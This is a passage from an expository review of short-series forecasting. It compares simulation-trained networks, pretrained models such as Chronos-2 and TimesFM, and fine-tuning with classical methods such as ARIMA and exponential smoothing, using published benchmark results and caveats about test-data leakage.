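Montero-Manso and Scharth compared the network's forecasts with those from maximum likelihood on simulated series of 16, 32 and 64 points, using 20,000 series of each length. With enough training, the network had the lower error on more than half of the series at each length. The longer the series, the more training examples it needed to do this. It also needed more training for the model with three smoothing parameters than for the model with one. The published curves are smoothed, so they show the order of the results better than the exact sizes.

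The network's advantage disappears on longer series. The average squared errors of the two methods converged well before the maximum length of 64, and Montero-Manso and Scharth expect maximum likelihood to be difficult to beat on very long series. If the network's benefit comes from prior knowledge, it should shrink as the series grows and provides more of the information itself.

A network trained in this way had a mean absolute percentage error of 17.33 on the 1,001 real series of the first M-competition, compared with 18.55 for maximum likelihood applied to the same class of models. Maximum likelihood fits the data one step at a time, but the competition scored forecasts up to 18 steps ahead. A classical method that minimises the average error over one to three steps scored 17.63, so choosing a better target accounts for 0.92 of the 1.22-point difference and the network accounts for at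 most 0.30. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the network covers only additive models and its score leaves out two observations that made the percentage error unstable.

### Pretrained forecasters

A pretrained forecaster extends the same idea by training once on a huge and varied collection of series, most of them real. To forecast a new series, the analyst supplies its history as input and leaves the model's weights fixed, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

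*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes two common ways to turn a series into input for these models. Amazon's Chronos rescales the values and sorts them into numbered bins, then predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. TimesFM and Moirai group neighbouring values into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. In both cases the model has to identify the kind of series from its history alone, and a very short history provides little information for doing so.

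Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, measured how much data classical methods need to match pretrained models. They used 30 datasets and six pretrained models from the Chronos, Moirai and Lag-Llama families, with 2.4 million to 311 million parameters. The methods they call classical were the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost. They fitted each of these to the latest 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data.

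Their break-even point is the number of observations at which a classical method first matches the best pretrained model. The simpler method is therefore usually the one catching up, whereas with the break-even sample size used so far, it was the flexible method.

On 16 of the 30 datasets, the best pretrained model beat the classical methods at every training-set size tested. On the other 14, a classical method caught up at between 21 and 22,177 observations. On ten of those 14, the classical method was already ahead at the smallest size it could be fitted to, so the true break-even point may be lower. On two of the 14, the pretrained model was ahead again once the classical methods had all the training data.

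Jerome and Simon could not predict the outcome from simple properties of a series. A model using length, seasonal strength, noise and autocorrelation classified 40% of the datasets correctly, compared with 53% for always guessing that pretrained models would stay ahead. Classical methods caught up early on smooth, persistent series, which a simple method can extend from a few recent values. Jerome and Simon had expected this to happen on noisy series, where a pretrained model has little to transfer.

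The seven datasets with fewer than 150 training observations are the most relevant to short series. The MASE values are for classical methods fitted to all the training data:

| Dataset | Training observations | Best pretrained model, MASE | Best classical method, MASE | Classical method first ahead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 quarterly | 26 | 0.279 | 0.564 | Not reached |
| M4 monthly | 46 | 0.357 | 0.351 | 46 |
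| M3 monthly | 49 | 2.061 | 0.602 | 24 |
| Hospital, monthly | 50 | 1.218 | 0.831 | 25 |
| Retail, weekly | 54 | 0.227 | 0.232 | Not reached |
| COVID deaths, daily | 127 | 1.381 | 1.316 | 25 |
| Tourism, monthly | 145 | 1.364 | 1.108 | 29 |

A classical method was ahead on five of the seven, although two of the seven results were nearly ties. Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a pretrained model for seasonal series with fewer than 700 training observations and checking again as data accumulate, mainly because classical methods could not be fitted to a small part of such a short history. Once those methods had the whole training portion, they overtook the pretrained model on five of the ten datasets the rule covers.

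The table is also weaker evidence than it looks. The test used the last fifth of each series, which is long enough for only one forecast window in five of these seven datasets. The very large gap on the M3 monthly data comes from one window in one series.

### Fine-tuning on a short series

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on the new series. This brings back the problem that pretraining avoids, because the short series again determines some of the weights. Jerome and Simon mainly used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

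With all the training data, the best fine-tuned model had an error more than 5% lower than the best zero-shot model on only three of the 30 datasets. On 11 datasets its error was more than 5% higher, and the largest losses were on short series:

| Dataset | Training observations | Increase in error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| M4 weekly | 227 | 52% |
| M4 monthly | 46 | 51% |
| M3 quarterly | 26 | 28% |
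| Tourism, monthly | 145 | 23% |
| M4 hourly | 420 | 15% |

Updating all the weights was even riskier. Fine-tuned this way on at most 5% of the hospital data, the largest Moirai model had a MASE between 20 and 26, compared with 1.22 for the best zero-shot model.

Jerome and Simon consider the losses on short series consistent with overfitting. The training settings may have contributed, since every model was trained for at least 50 steps at a fixed learning rate, however little data there was. Fewer steps or a lower learning rate might have reduced the losses.

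In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned TimesFM, a model with about 500 million parameters, on two years of daily electricity use from one home. Its mean absolute error was 4.49 for forecasts 128 days ahead. SAMFormer, a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, averaged 4.28 after training from scratch on the same data.

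This is a small difference on one series, and the study didn't compare either result with a naive or exponential smoothing forecast. In the zero-shot test with the same history and horizon, TimesFM had an error of 4.63 and TiRex, another pretrained model, had 3.78. If the test periods were the same, TiRex made the best forecasts even though it had no training on the home's data.

### What the break-even points leave out

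The setup of Jerome and Simon's comparison favors pretrained models at small sample sizes. A zero-shot model always received the history before the forecast, up to its input limit. A classical method could also use that history when forecasting, but its parameters were estimated from only the chosen fraction of the training data. At the 2% mark, the pretrained model might have received about 2,000 values, while ARIMA's coefficients were estimated from no more than 200. The results apply to an analyst who has a long history but fits a model to only part of it. They do not show how the methods would compare on a series that had just begun, when both would have equally little data.

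The classical methods were restricted in other ways. Even with all the training data available, ARIMA and exponential smoothing used at most the latest 200 observations and a seasonal cycle of at most 24 steps, so they could not represent the 52-step yearly cycle in weekly data. One of the 16 datasets on which pretrained models stayed ahead is a weekly record of influenza-like illness with such a cycle. XGBoost used undifferenced values, which puts it at a disadvantage on series with a trend.

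Many of the datasets were originally large collections of series, and Jerome and Simon reduced each collection to one series by standardising a sample of its members and averaging them. Averaging cancels some of the noise, although the averaged hospital series was still the noisiest of the 30 by the study's measure. For these datasets, the break-even points describe an average of many series and may not hold for any one of them. The results reflect models available in early 2026, and newer models may shift the break-even points. The study did not test Chronos-2, which had already appeared in 2025.

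### Newer models and leaked test data

Newer pretrained models score very well on large benchmarks. Chen and Wang report July 2026 results for GIFT-Eval, a set of 97 forecasting tasks. Its score measures the accuracy of a range of predicted quantiles relative to the seasonal naive forecast, which scores 1, and lower scores are better. Automatic ARIMA scored 0.912, compared with 0.516 for Moirai-2.0, 0.490 for TimesFM-2.5 and 0.485 for Chronos-2. These averages do not separate short series from long ones.

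Scores like these can be too good if test data leaked into pretraining. If a model was trained on an outcome, its error on that outcome is an in-sample error, not a forecast error. Leakage can also be indirect. A model trained on 2020 sales from one chain of shops contains information about the pandemic that nobody had in 2019, which could help it "forecast" 2020 sales at another chain. Chen and Wang count both kinds as leakage, but they don't count training on related series or on an earlier part of the same series.

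According to the documentation for the three models, no GIFT-Eval test data leaked into their training, but Chen and Wang point out that nobody has independently audited the complete training data. Testing a model on outcomes recorded after its training ended is safer. Jerome and Simon used public benchmarks, so the same doubt applies to their results. Networks trained only on simulations avoid this problem because their training data contains no real series.

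*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tested six newer models on three series, two of them recent recordings outside the known training data. One was hourly electricity use in Poland. With about ten days of history and a horizon of 12 hours, the best pretrained models had an sMAPE of about 3.9%, compared with 14% for ARIMA. This is good evidence that the models can forecast data they have not seen, but the size of the gap is misleading because ARIMA had a fixed form that probably missed the daily cycle, and the study has no seasonal naive forecast for comparison.

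History length also affected the accuracy of the pretrained models. On the electricity series, Chronos-2's sMAPE at a 24-hour horizon fell from 6.7% with 120 hourly values to 4.4% with 624. The other new recording counted vehicles at a road junction every second. With 180 values, TimesFM had an sMAPE of 36%, worse than the 31.5% of PatchTST, a small network trained on the series itself. TimesFM improved to 21% with 1,260 values, while PatchTST worsened to 52% with 2,460. The third series was the price of a US share index fund, which is public and may have been in the training data. TiRex's sMAPE for forecasts five days ahead fell from 1.40% with 25 daily prices to 1.26% with 509. For the next day's price, its sMAPE of 0.80% was no better than the 0.79% of a random walk with drift.

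The clearest recent test on short series uses much older data. Montero-Manso and Scharth added Chronos-2 to the results of the first M-competition, where the monthly series average about 73 observations and the yearly ones about 25. These are median absolute percentage errors:

| Steps ahead | Winters' exponential smoothing | Chronos-2 | Network trained on simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
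| 4 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| 12 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| 18 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.9 |

Winters' method, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend and seasonality, was one of the original M1 entries. It was more accurate than Chronos-2 up to six steps ahead and about as accurate after that. The M1 series have been public for decades, so any leakage into Chronos-2's training data would have favoured Chronos-2.

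This result differs from the earlier test on M4 series cut to 24 months, in which TimesFM-3 had a 5% lower error than an average of three classical methods. The two tests used different models, series and error measures, so they do not contradict each other. In both, the gap between pretrained and classical methods was far smaller than on GIFT-Eval.
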